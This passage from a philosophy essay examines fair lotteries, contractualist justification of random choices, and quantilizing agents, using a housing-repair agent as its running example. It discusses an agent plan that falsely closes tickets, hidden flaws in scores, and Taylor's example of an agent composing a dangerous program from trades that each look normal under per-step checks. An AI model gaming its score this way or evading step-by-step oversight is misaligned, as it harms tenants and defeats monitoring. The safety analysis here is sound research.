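The average loss from the lottery is the same in the first and last rows, at just under one percentage point. But the two lotteries seem very different. The first gives the weaker claimant a 49% chance of a kidney that would help him almost as much as it would help his rival, while the last gives him a 1% chance of a kidney that would almost certainly be wasted on him.

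Brad Hooker raised this objection in 2005. In his example, one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a little finger. Even if a life is a thousand times more important than a finger, he sees no reason to give the second person one chance in a thousand. He thinks it is completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

Piller finds the example misleading because a life is a much greater benefit than a finger, so people may be reacting to the benefit and not to fairness. He prefers a case where two people finish a shared task and one can go home early. If one did nine hours of work and the other did one, a weighted lottery would give the second person a 10% chance of going home. Piller agrees with Hooker that it would be seriously unfair if the second person won. But if one worked only slightly longer, he thinks the other should have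 a chance.

Piller argues that Broome's theory can accommodate both judgments. Refusing to hold a lottery is unfair to the person with the weaker claim, who loses any chance of winning. Holding one risks the greater unfairness of passing over the stronger claim. With claims of 51 and 49, refusing takes away a 49% chance, while the lottery risks only a slightly unfair result. With claims of 90 and 10, refusing takes away only a 10% chance, while the lottery risks a much more unfair result. Weighing these two kinds of unfairness takes judgment, but Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are of similar strength. Broome also wrote that lotteries suit claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

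The strength of a claim also depends on what it is a claim to. If patients have a claim to survive, a better prognosis may make the claim stronger. If they have a claim to medical treatment, the patients with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 may have equal claims, and fairness would favor an even coin toss. The hospital could still give the kidney to the patient with the 0.99 probability, but its reason would be that the benefit outweighs the unfairness. People have to decide what the patients have a claim to before they choose any odds, and they can easily overlook that decision when they use an agent's score.

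### Lotteries near the cut-off

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to software that predicts who should get a job interview, a medical treatment or public assistance. They derive two conditions from it:

- People with stronger claims must have a better chance.
- Stronger claims must not completely override weaker ones, so everyone with a claim must have some chance.

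Always choosing the top-ranked people violates both conditions, because everyone below the cut-off has the same chance, which is zero. An even lottery violates the first whenever claims differ, while a weighted lottery satisfies both. If there are several places, the program draws one person, removes that person from the list, recalculates the odds and draws again. For example, if three people have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and there are two places, their chances of getting one are about 92%, 78% and 29%.

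Jain and colleagues also argue that predictions about people are too uncertain to always follow. A person may have a strong claim that looks weak because the training data included few similar people. In one American income dataset, 95% of people had recorded characteristics that appeared in both the high-income and low-income groups. Two equally accurate models can also disagree about the same person. If an organization always follows one of them, the same people keep bearing that model's mistakes.

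Uncertainty alone doesn't make a lottery the most accurate method. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that if an organization knows the probabilities linking its evaluations to people's true quality, some deterministic choice always gives the highest expected value. This is a version of the averaging argument. An organization that knows those probabilities therefore needs a reason of fairness to randomize, such as Jain and colleagues' concern about who bears the mistakes.

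They respond to Hooker's objection with a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims win automatically, those with the weakest lose automatically, and the program draws lots only among people near the cut-off. This gives up their second condition for people with very weak claims. If Piller reads Broome correctly, the partial lottery is closer to Broome's view than a lottery that includes everyone.

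Jain and colleagues tested partial lotteries on 2003 records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no assistance. They assumed that people likely to stay unemployed for at least a year had the strongest claims to job-search help and training, and that there were places for a quarter of the group. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed that long was correct 63.3% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. In the whole group, 44% stayed unemployed for at least a year.

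The partial lottery gave half the places to the top eighth of people and allocated the rest at random among the next quarter, who each had roughly an even chance. Accuracy among those selected fell by 0.8%. The loss was small because the model could barely distinguish people near the cut-off, which is also why it seems unfair to let its ranking decide between them.

Another test used 11 versions of a model, each trained on a different sample of the data. Anyone whom all 11 selected got a place, and the others' odds depended on how many versions selected them. With one kind of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered accuracy by 0.2%. Using the same amount of randomness near the cut-off lowered accuracy by 0.6%. Randomizing where the models disagree is therefore better than randomizing where scores are close, if an organization has the resources to train several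 models.

These results show that an organization can use a lottery and lose little by its own measure, but that measure may not capture people's claims. A parent with three children may have a stronger claim to job training than a single person who faces the same risk of long unemployment, yet a lottery based on that risk alone would give them the same chance.

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice. A court has to decide each case on its own evidence and doesn't have a limited number of acquittals to share among defendants, so randomizing verdicts would be unfair even if the court were very uncertain. The same applies to some of the housing authority's decisions, such as whether a tenant has broken her lease, though it may draw lots for a scarce repair visit.

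### Rejected by everyone

A person who loses one lottery may win another, whereas a person whom every organization ranks just below its cut-off gets nothing from any of them. Jain and colleagues measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker. If there are n people and m decision-makers, it is:

(1/n) × Σ r₁(i) × r₂(i) × ... × rₘ(i)

Here r₁(i) is 1 if the first decision-maker rejects person i and 0 otherwise, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other decision-makers. The product is 1 only if every decision-maker rejects person i.

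Suppose three charities each have 50 heaters for the same 200 households. If they all give heaters to the top 50 households on the same ranking, the other 150 get nothing, an exclusion rate of 75%. If each charity instead holds its own even lottery, a household's chance of losing all three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, so the rate falls to about 42%. If each gives 25 heaters to the top 25 households and draws lots for the other 25 heaters among the next 50 households, the rate under this partial lottery is about 66%.

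Companies often share a ranking system. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, use the same vendor for automated hiring tools. In their simulations, each decision-maker could accept a quarter of the applicants and saw everyone's claims with small errors. When claims followed a bell curve and there were more than two decision-makers, accepting a 2% loss in expected utility reduced the exclusion rate by more than 20%.

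The reduction depends on the draws being independent. If the three charities used the same software with the same seed, the same households would win all three lotteries. If the charities could share their records, they would do better without a lottery, because each could skip the households that another had already helped. Only 50 households, or 25%, would then get nothing. Lotteries are most useful when organizations can't coordinate, as with competing employers.

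Early decisions can also affect later ones. A patient who gets treatment becomes healthier, which may raise her predicted benefit from the next treatment. Jain and colleagues argue that an early lottery can stop a small initial difference from growing into a lasting advantage. A lottery helps most when many people start with similar claims and winning once greatly improves their prospects.

### Smoother lotteries

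Organizations that fund research have used partial lotteries since 2013, when New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots for some grants. In a common design, the best proposals win, the worst lose, and those in the middle have equal chances. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, show that one reviewer's opinion can matter too much in this design, because a proposal's chances still change abruptly at the cutoffs between groups.

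In one example, eight proposals compete for two grants. One wins automatically, and two others have equal chances of getting the second grant. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by a point, it enters the lottery and its chance rises from zero to a third, while the other two proposals' chances fall from a half to a third. In real reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing lottery designs.

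Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes each person's chance rise steadily with the score:

p = w × u + b, with anything below 0 changed to 0 and anything above 1 changed to 1

Here u is the person's score and w controls how steeply the chance rises with it. The program chooses b so that the chances add up to the number of places. Suppose four households with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 need repair visits, and only two visits are available. With w = 2, b is −0.6, and the households' chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If a new assessment raises the second household's score to 0.45, its chance rises only to 25% and the third household's falls to 75%.

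A smaller w spreads the chances more evenly, and a larger w brings the lottery closer to choosing the top scores. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule equally resistant to small changes in scores can have a much smaller worst-case loss of quality. They also compare this lottery with softmax, which is smooth too, but whose guaranteed limit on lost quality is higher by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Softmax also gives every candidate some chance, even those with very weak claims, so Hooker's objection applies to it more strongly.

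The smooth lottery relies on the size of each score. When an organization trusts only rough ranges for the scores, the earlier paper by Goldberg, Fanti and Shah offers a method called MERIT. It sets the odds to maximize the expected number of top candidates selected in the worst case the ranges allow. If Ana's need is between 6 and 9 and Ben's is between 7 and 8, either could have the stronger claim. Choosing Ana outright might pass over the person with the stronger claim, whereas an even toss guarantees that person a 50% chance of being selected.

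Goldberg and colleagues add a rule for ranges that don't overlap. If Ana's range is 8 to 9 and Ben's is 3 to 4, Ben can't win a place unless Ana does. The rule excludes the result that Hooker found unfair. But it can conflict with smoothness when ranges are very narrow, because a tiny change in a score can reverse two people's order and move someone's chance from 100% to zero. An organization should therefore use narrow ranges only if it can measure claims that precisely.

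### Quantilizers and softmax as fair lotteries

All of these lotteries base people's odds on their claims, or at least on an estimate of them. To see whether quantilizers and softmax policies do the same, suppose each of plans A to D sends the crew to a different household. Suppose also, for now, that the plans' scores of 10, 9, 8 and 2 measure the strength of each household's claim.

| Household | Claim | Proportional lottery | Softmax, T = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 |
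|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 34.5% | 66.5% | 5% |
| B | 9 | 31% | 24.5% | 45% |
| C | 8 | 27.6% | 9% | 50% |
| D | 2 | 6.9% | 0.02% | 0 |

Softmax satisfies both of Jain and colleagues' conditions, since stronger claims have better odds and everyone has some chance. But it exaggerates the differences between claims. Household A's claim is only 11% stronger than B's, yet its chance is 2.7 times as high. No single temperature fixes this, because A and B would need a temperature of about 9.5 to have the right odds relative to each other, while C and D would need about 4.3.

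The mismatch arises because softmax odds depend on the difference between scores, whereas proportional odds depend on the ratio. If the authority used the natural logarithm of each claim as the score, softmax at temperature 1 would give each household a weight equal to its claim, because e^(ln c) = c, and the result would be Broome's weighted lottery. But ordinary proxy scores aren't designed this way. If the score counts how many complaints a visit would close, for example, softmax favors tenants who complain often over those who suffer without complaining.

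The quantilizer fails both conditions. Household A has the strongest claim but only a 5% chance, because the dispatchers rarely sent a crew there. If they were neglecting Household A, the lottery continues that neglect.

A quantilizer can act as a fair lottery if its base distribution gives equal odds to people with equal claims. With a base of 25% for each household and q = 0.75, it would give A, B and C a one-third chance each and exclude D. This is the common kind of partial lottery, and it is reasonable if the three claims are too close to rank. But this base no longer describes what human dispatchers do, so the authority loses the guarantee that the agent's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of theirs. That guarantee requires a base that follows trusted human conduct, and such a base also makes the lottery fair only if the dispatchers were already treating tenants fairly.

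The authority doesn't need either kind of policy to treat Ana and Ben fairly. Its staff can decide what counts as a claim to a repair visit, how strong each claim is and how close two claims must be before a lottery settles them. The agent can apply those rules the same way every time and call a separate program to make the draw. If the agent also chooses at random among ways of fixing Ana's boiler, the authority needs a reason other than fairness between Ana and Ben, because Ben's claim has no bearing on that choice.

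## Can a random choice be justified to the person it leaves worse off?

Suppose the authority tosses a coin to choose between Ana and Ben, and Ana loses. Ben has heat by midnight, and Ana asks why she in particular should accept the result. The authority would not answer her question by saying that its rules are best for tenants overall.

Contractualism is a family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends on whether it can be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that people can object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

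Many small complaints therefore don't add up to a large one. In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so the station must rescue him however many people are watching.

Contractualism is harder to apply when nobody knows who will lose. Contractualists disagree about whether a person's complaint depends on her prospects before the draw or on what happens to her after it.

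### Prospects or outcomes

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which the two views conflict. A virus will kill a million children unless they are all vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be made. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

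Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 to a child, a life with one paralyzed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Ex ante contractualists compare these prospects and choose the second vaccine. Ex post contractualists compare outcomes and choose the first, because they expect the second to leave about 1,000 children dead, each with a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg.

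Frick and Aaron James defend ex ante versions of contractualism, while Sophia Reibetanz and Rüger defend ex post versions. Scanlon started on the ex post side, but in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) he argued that risk should sometimes count ex ante.

In his main argument, Frick considers the children one at a time. If only one child were at risk, a doctor who cared about her would choose the second vaccine. Adding more children with the same prospects, even a million, gives the doctor no reason to switch. The ex post view also seems to forbid too much, since air travel and large construction projects are almost certain to kill someone eventually.

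Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds that the ex post view can make the answer depend on who decides. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless officials release a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. The chance that anyone dies is about 1% in a county of 450,000 people and 63% across a state of 40 million. An ex post contractualist might therefore let the county release the chemical but forbid the state to, even though each resident faces the same choice between losing a finger and taking a tiny risk of death.

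The ex ante view also has problems. In Reibetanz's example, a hundred laborers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. The only person who can remove the mine would catch pneumonia by doing so, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each laborer has a 1% risk of injury, so each has an ex ante complaint only a tenth as strong as a complaint about pneumonia, and the view allows the person to leave the mine in place. Reibetanz objects that someone will certainly be injured, and that not knowing who is no reason to discount the injury.

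Rüger makes a similar point with 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave the hostages with minor permanent scars. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, under contractualism you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1/26 chance of being in that box. If a life without scars counts as 10, a life with scars as 9.5 and death as 0, shooting at the one box gives every hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the others. On the ex ante view, you should then let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should matter.

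Steuwer avoids this result with a version of the ex ante view that distinguishes objective chance from ignorance. Someone is already in the ordinary box, so that person is doomed and has a full complaint, even though nobody can name her. If a random process after the injection determines which children the vaccine fails, the children who die are luckless. Each of them really had a 99.9% chance of surviving, so Steuwer discounts their complaints accordingly.

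Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story that may not be true. Pilots at an Allied air base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half would have flown one-way missions and died, while the other half stayed safe. That would have cut deaths from about 75 in 100 to 50, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if the pilots boarded their planes without knowing which ones were doomed. But giving every pilot a chance would mean 25 more deaths in every hundred, which is a lot to accept. The distinction is more convincing when neither option leads to more deaths than the other.

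### "You could easily have won"

Kai Spiekermann, in *Good Reasons for Losers*, uses the same distinction to ask what we can say to someone after she has lost. He argues that whoever runs a lottery should be able to tell the loser truthfully that the odds were fair and that the result could easily have gone the other way. He compares four ways of choosing between two people with equal claims. For Ana and Ben, they would work like this:

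- **Coin toss.** The authority tosses a coin when it has to decide.
- **University lottery.** Twenty-five years ago, Ana and Ben each drew a lottery number that determined which city they studied in. The authority looks up the old numbers and helps whoever had the lower one.
- **Symmetric conception.** Exactly one of them was conceived on an even date, and nobody knows which. The authority runs a test and helps that person.
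- **Asymmetric conception.** The authority helps Ana if she was conceived on an even date, and otherwise helps Ben. His own date is irrelevant.

As far as anyone knows, each method gives Ana and Ben a 50% chance, but Spiekermann thinks the coin toss gives the loser a better reason. If Ana loses the toss, the slightest change in it could have made her win. To win by the university lottery, she would have needed a different number, which could have sent her to another city and a different life. The Ana who would have won might then have little in common with the Ana who lost.

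The conception lotteries are worse because a different date would almost certainly have meant a different sperm, and so a child with different genes, and the winner would not have been Ana. In the asymmetric version, this problem affects only her. If Ben loses, he can reasonably think that he would have won if someone else's date had been different. Spiekermann considers that version unfair because it gives the two possible losers reasons of unequal strength.

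He draws four conditions from these cases. The loser herself must have been able to win, and only a small change should have been needed. She should have been much the same person if she had won, and the lottery should give both possible losers an equally good reason. He counts only the ways she could have won with the lottery working as intended. Ana might also have won if a clerk had mixed up the names, but that possibility doesn't help justify the lottery.

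Spiekermann gives two reasons why this should matter to Ana. Telling her that she would have won if she had been a different person fails to respect the person she is. She may also feel let down when she learns that she spent the evening hoping for something that an event decades earlier had already ruled out. Unlike Broome's idea of a chance as surrogate satisfaction, this argument doesn't require the chance to stand in for the heat.

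Other writers on lotteries, including Jon Elster, hold that it makes no difference when the random event happens, because one such event anywhere in the process is enough to make the result random. Spiekermann accepts the mathematics and agrees that an old lottery number can be impartial. But if the authority could have tossed a coin, it still has to explain to Ana why it used the old number instead.

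### Risks that people don't choose

Spiekermann extends the argument from lotteries to risky policies. Suppose a vaccine will kill 1,000 of a million children because of their genes, and there is no time to find out which ones. On the available evidence, each child faces a 0.1% risk, the same as with a vaccine that kills 1,000 at random. Frick sees no important difference between the two vaccines. He argues that someone with a ticket for a truly random lottery should happily swap it for a ticket with the same odds in a lottery whose winning number was fixed in advance, if the swap came with a little cash.

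Spiekermann replies that someone who buys a losing scratch card could easily have picked a different one, while a child with the fatal genes could never have benefited from the vaccine. He then changes the example so that the victims survive, with a disability and constant pain, and can ask for an explanation. Doctors who used the random vaccine could truthfully tell them that they might easily have been cured, but doctors who used the other vaccine could not. He considers this an extra reason to avoid risks whose victims are already fixed, but doesn't think it gives victims a veto over every risky policy.

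Frick seems right about the ticket, since its holder cares only about winning. Spiekermann's point concerns what she can be told after she loses, and it is hard to say how much that explanation is worth. He admits it is an open empirical question whether people value real chance when they face major losses. Someone in constant pain may find little comfort in either explanation. His argument is strongest when the better draw takes no more resources than the worse one, as is usually true of a coin toss.

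### Could it really have gone the other way?

If the laws of physics fix every event in advance, the coin was always going to land as it did, and it seems false to tell Ana that she could have won. Spiekermann replies by defining objective chance in terms of the best evidence that any person could have. To predict a high, fast-spinning toss that bounces on the floor, an observer would need impossibly precise knowledge of the hand, the air, the coin and the floor. (Without the bounce, a coin toss is slightly predictable.) The coin therefore has a 50% objective chance of landing heads, even though a being with perfect knowledge could predict the result.

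Once the coin has landed under a cup, however, the objective chance of heads is either 0% or 100%. Anyone who hasn't looked is still uncertain of the result, but lifting the cup would reveal it.

Steuwer defends a similar view by considering what people can choose to do. Tossing a coin with a force of 0.18345 to 0.18348 newtons might always produce heads, and a slightly larger force tails, but nobody can control their force that precisely. A person can only choose to toss the coin, and that choice doesn't determine how it lands.

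Some philosophers still hold that a deterministic world contains no chance. They can defend lotteries as a way to keep bad reasons out of a decision, but Spiekermann points out that a biased coin would do this just as well if nobody knew which side it favored. For anyone who isn't persuaded, he suggests a device that generates numbers from quantum events, which our best physical theories treat as truly random.

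### Draws made by a computer

What the authority can tell Ana depends on when something unpredictable last affected the result, and on whether changing that thing would have changed her. This is true even though a computer's seed may seem to fix every result from the start, before anyone has seen it.

The statement is best supported when the program makes the draw at decision time. The program could take a number from radioactive decay after the two requests arrive, or take its seed from the clock, to the millionth of a second, when a dispatcher presses a button. Nobody can choose or predict the exact microsecond, just as nobody can choose the exact force of a coin toss. If the dispatcher had pressed the button an instant later, Ana might have won, and she would have been the same person. Either method supports the statement about as well as a coin toss does.

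The claim that Ana could easily have won is harder to support if the seed was fixed years earlier. Suppose engineers chose a seed at random in 2021, and the program has worked through the same sequence ever since. The next number was already fixed when Ana's boiler failed, but her place in the sequence may not have been. If it wasn't, the authority can truthfully say that she could easily have won, because she would have received a different number if another tenant had called first.

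The answer is different if the program calculates each tenant's number from the 2021 seed and her account number alone. Ana's number was then already fixed on the night of the failure, like a coin that has been tossed but not uncovered, so her hopes that evening were empty. A different seed in 2021 might have helped her without making her a different person, so this case is still better than the university lottery. But if earlier draws from the same seed also decided which apartment she got, a different seed might have given her a different life as well.

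A predictable sequence may not support the statement at all. Suppose the program restarts every night with the same seed, sorts the names alphabetically and always picks the first of two. Anyone who had run it before would know that Ben couldn't win against Ana. If nobody had noticed, the authority could honestly tell Ben that it hadn't favored Ana, but it couldn't tell him that he might easily have won. If a staff member had noticed, even the claim of impartiality would be in doubt, because that person could have decided which nights to use the program.

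The statement can still hold when the numbers are predictable in principle. Someone with the code and the 2021 seed could list every future number without knowing which one Ana would get, if that depended on the order of calls. The statement fails when the person making the prediction could also have known which tenant would get which number.

If a language-model agent picks a household while writing its plan, nobody knows the odds. The authority could then say that Ana might have won, but not that she had a fair chance.

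### The family without heat

Suppose the agent's draw selects plan C, and a family spends the night without heating. They learn that plan A scored 10 and plan C scored 8, and they complain, "You had a better plan and did not use it." The authority's answer depends on why it held a draw.

In the first version, plan A would have sent the crew to this family and plan C sent it to another household. The two had equal claims, and plan A scored higher only because the family lives closer to the depot. The authority held an even draw between them, and its best reply would be something like this:

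> You and another household needed heat equally last night, and we had only one crew. If we had sent it to you, they would have been cold instead. A shorter drive wasn't a good enough reason to put you first, so we gave each of you an even chance and made the draw when we had to decide. You still have a claim to heat, and the crew will come to you first this morning.

This reply answers the complaint. Plan A was better for the family, but plan C was better for the other household, which could have made the same complaint if the authority had chosen plan A without a draw. The authority gave up a shorter drive, and neither household had any claim to it.

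The reply is weaker if the scores measured need. A lottery with odds proportional to the scores would have given the family a 10/18 chance, or about 56%. The authority could say it gave them the better odds, but the family could answer that the household with the weaker claim won.

In the second version, all four plans repair the family's own boiler. Plan A promised heat by evening, and plan C took until morning. The authority used the quantilizer with q = 0.2 because it suspected that its scores were missing something. No other household benefited from the delay. Its best reply would be different:

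> Plan A had the highest score, but we didn't know that it was the best. Our scores can miss serious faults, and our dispatchers hardly ever choose plan A. We tried to find out why and couldn't. An agent that always followed the score might have left you with no repair at all. We therefore limit how often it uses plans that our dispatchers rarely choose, and we accept that some repairs will take longer. Yours took longer, and we will compensate you for the night.

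This reply leaves out that the draw could easily have gone the other way. That would be true in Spiekermann's sense, which is that a small change could have reversed the result, however likely that was, but telling the family would make matters worse. A different result in the fairness case would have left another household cold, whereas here, if the score was right, it would have left nobody cold. The family would hear that the authority had been willing to use plan A and had let chance decide whether they would be cold that evening.

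Spiekermann's statement works for lotteries because people are competing for something scarce, and for social risks because the risk comes with a benefit and can't be avoided. A precautionary draw fits neither description, because nobody was competing with the family and the authority chose to add the randomness.

The agent can still argue that the draw improved the family's prospects. The draw lowers their score by 1.45 points on average, but if plan A has a hidden flaw, the draw cuts their chance of being harmed by it by 95 percentage points. If the flaw would make them lose 100 points, the draw is better than always using plan A when the probability of the flaw is above about 1.5%.

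The family can reply that the authority had more than those two choices. If it distrusted only plan A, it could have used plan B every time, losing just one point and avoiding the flaw. The authority has no good answer to that. If it distrusted all the scores, however, it could have defended always using plan C, which has a stronger guarantee than this quantilizer, and the family would still have been cold. Their real objection would then be to the authority's caution, and the authority would have to show that its doubts were reasonable.

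Frick's test, which Steuwer adopts, leads to the same conclusion. It requires every step of a policy to be justifiable to each person. Otherwise, a government could choose people at random for painful medical experiments and defend itself by saying everyone had good prospects before the selection. After the agent draws plan C, the authority can still change its mind. In the fairness case, switching to plan A would take heat from someone with an equal claim, so neither household has the stronger complaint. In the precautionary case, the authority has learned nothing new about the boiler or the plans from the draw, so it can go ahead with plan C only if it could have defended choosing that plan without a draw.

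It would be more useful to tell a different family that the result could easily have gone the other way. Suppose the draw had selected plan A, and plan A turned out to repair nothing. An agent that always used plan A would have been certain to leave that family without repairs, because the flaw was there from the start. The quantilizer gave them a 95% chance of avoiding it, and the authority could truthfully say so. An ex post contractualist would still ask why the draw included a plan that might leave someone without any repair.

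Even a good reply doesn't settle what the authority should do for the family afterward. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't show that people harmed by useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. The difficulty arises here because a cold night doesn't change the family's prospects before the draw. But the family was cold because of a precaution meant to protect every tenant, so the others should help compensate them through the authority's budget. In the fairness case, the family's claim to heat also remains unmet. The authority knew before either draw that someone might be cold, so it should have had a portable heater ready to deliver that night.

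## What changes when the agent draws again and again?

A 5% risk of plan A may be tolerable for one family on one night. But the housing agent works every night, and an organization could run thousands of copies of it. Suppose again that plan A closes tickets without repairing anything, doing 100 points of harm each time, and that the agent is the quantilizer with q = 0.2.

### How small odds add up

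If the draws are independent and the agent chooses plan A with probability p on each of n nights, the probability that it does so at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 30 nights, the agent has about a 79% chance of choosing A at least once. The human dispatchers, who choose A 1% of the time, have about a 26% chance.

The quantilizer's guarantee still holds as a ratio. The agent averages 1.5 false closures a month and the dispatchers 0.3, so it does five times as much harm over a month, just as it does in one night. But nothing limits the total harm, which averages 150 points over a month and 1,825 over a year.

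If 10,000 copies of the agent each handle one repair a night, about 500 families will get plan A every night. The number will almost never exceed 600, because chance variations largely cancel out in a group that size. Nobody can predict which families will get plan A, but the authority can have 600 portable heaters ready.

Risk accumulates in the same way when a language model answers many requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give one a day on average if it gets a million requests a day. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced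 at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. An authority that tested its agent once on each kind of job could therefore miss failures that would appear after months of use.

Testing every job 10,000 times is slow, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. Suppose the unsafe version chooses plan A half the time, and the real agent is 500 times less likely to choose it. Each A then counts as 1/500, so the estimate for the real agent is 0.1%. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also found that innocent changes in the wording of a request could change the odds of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to the odds for similar ones.

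When the odds differ from job to job, the probability of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose 990 ordinary jobs each have a 0.01% chance of failure and 10 unusual ones each have a 10% chance. The chance of at least one failure is about 9% for the ordinary jobs alone and about 68% for all 1,000. A trial of 50 jobs picked at random has about a 60% chance of including none of the unusual ones.

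Jones, Tong and colleagues address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate each request's probability of a bad answer and study how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of requests grows. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test requests resemble the later ones, so a trial in July would be a poor guide to what the housing agent does in January.

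### Choosing plans for two nights

The guarantee covers a single choice, so the authority has to decide what counts as one. It could have the agent quantilize each night's plan separately or quantilize whole sequences of plans.

Jessica Taylor explained why this matters in a September 2015 post on quantilization. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 twice, and each number is its score. Under the base distribution, all numbers are equally likely. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.125, both numbers will be between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. If all the hidden harm comes from such pairs, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution.

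An agent that quantilizes the pair ranks all pairs by their total and draws from the top eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. One in eight of those has both numbers above 0.875, so the expected harm is only 8 times the base's. In general, n separate choices can multiply the worst-case harm by (1/q)^n, but a single choice among whole sequences can multiply it by at most 1/q.

The difference matters when choices do harm in combination. Suppose one false closure in an apartment does no lasting damage, but two in a row let the pipes freeze. The dispatchers would choose A on both nights 0.01% of the time. If the agent drew separately each night, it would do so 0.25% of the time. That is 25 times as often, although the agent chooses A only five times as often on any one night. If it quantilized the two nights as a pair, it would freeze the pipes at most 0.05% of the time, but its average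 score for the two nights would be 16.55, compared with 17.1 for separate draws.

Taylor gives a more extreme example, in which an agent buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the resulting file as a program. The agent could write a dangerous program this way even if every trade it made was at least 50% likely under the base distribution. Someone who checked each trade separately would see nothing unusual. Drawing each trade independently at random gives some protection, because trades chosen that way would be very unlikely to form a working program.

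Carey uses the broader unit in his games, where the options are whole policies and the score is the total for an entire episode. For the repair crew, the same approach would be safe but give up most of the gain in score. If the agent drew a whole month of plans from the top fifth of the dispatchers' possible months, it would average about 5.9 points a night, compared with 8.55 for nightly quantilizing and 5.11 for the dispatchers. It would also choose plan A on only about 1.4% of nights. A month in the top fifth still consists mostly of ordinary nights, with plan D on many of them.

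If the authority knows how harm builds up, it can protect tenants while restricting the agent less. It could let the agent choose A 5% of the time on an ordinary night but have it copy the dispatchers on the night after a false closure. The chance of two in a row would then be 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, the same limit that quantilizing the pair provides. But this works only if someone has noticed that consecutive failures are especially harmful.

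### One draw or many?

An agent can also draw once and keep the result. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a quantilizing agent that finds the situations with high observed rewards, picks one at random and stays there. If 100 situations qualify, and 99 are good but one has a falsely high reward, the agent has a 1% chance of staying in the bad one.

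The housing agent could likewise draw a plan on the first of the month and use it every night. For 30 nights of repairs, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Fresh draw each night | One draw for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nights with plan A | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average harm | 150 points | 150 points |
| Chance of at least one night with plan A | 79% | 5% |
| Chance of five or more | 1.6% | 5% |
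| Chance of all 30 | Practically zero | 5% |

A single draw causes the same average harm as repeated draws, but the harm is all or nothing. That is an advantage if the first failure does all the damage. If plan A would destroy the building in a gas explosion, the chance of losing it during the month is 5% with one draw and 79% with nightly draws. Ecoffet and Lehman's idea of drawing a moral theory once, before deployment, has the same appeal, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster doesn't grow with each decision.

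A single draw is worse than repeated draws if harm grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose the same building needs a repair every night, and a week without heat would put an elderly tenant in the hospital. The chance of seven false closures in a row during the month is less than one in 50 million if the agent draws every night, but 5% if it draws only once and no one intervenes.

Intervention also changes the averages. If the staff always discover a false closure the next morning and delete plan A, the harm stops after one night under either method. Nightly draws then cause an average of 79 points of harm, while a single draw causes only 5. But when the single draw selects B or C, the staff learn nothing about plan A, so it will still be on the list next month.

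Drawing once and keeping the result can also burden the same people every time. If Ana and Ben need the crew equally every night for a month, one toss would give all 30 visits to one of them. With nightly tosses, each has about a 96% chance of getting between 10 and 20 visits. Both methods give them equal chances beforehand, but nightly tosses produce much fairer results. But the result of each toss doesn't depend on who was cold the night before, so the authority would do better to toss once to decide who goes first and then alternate.

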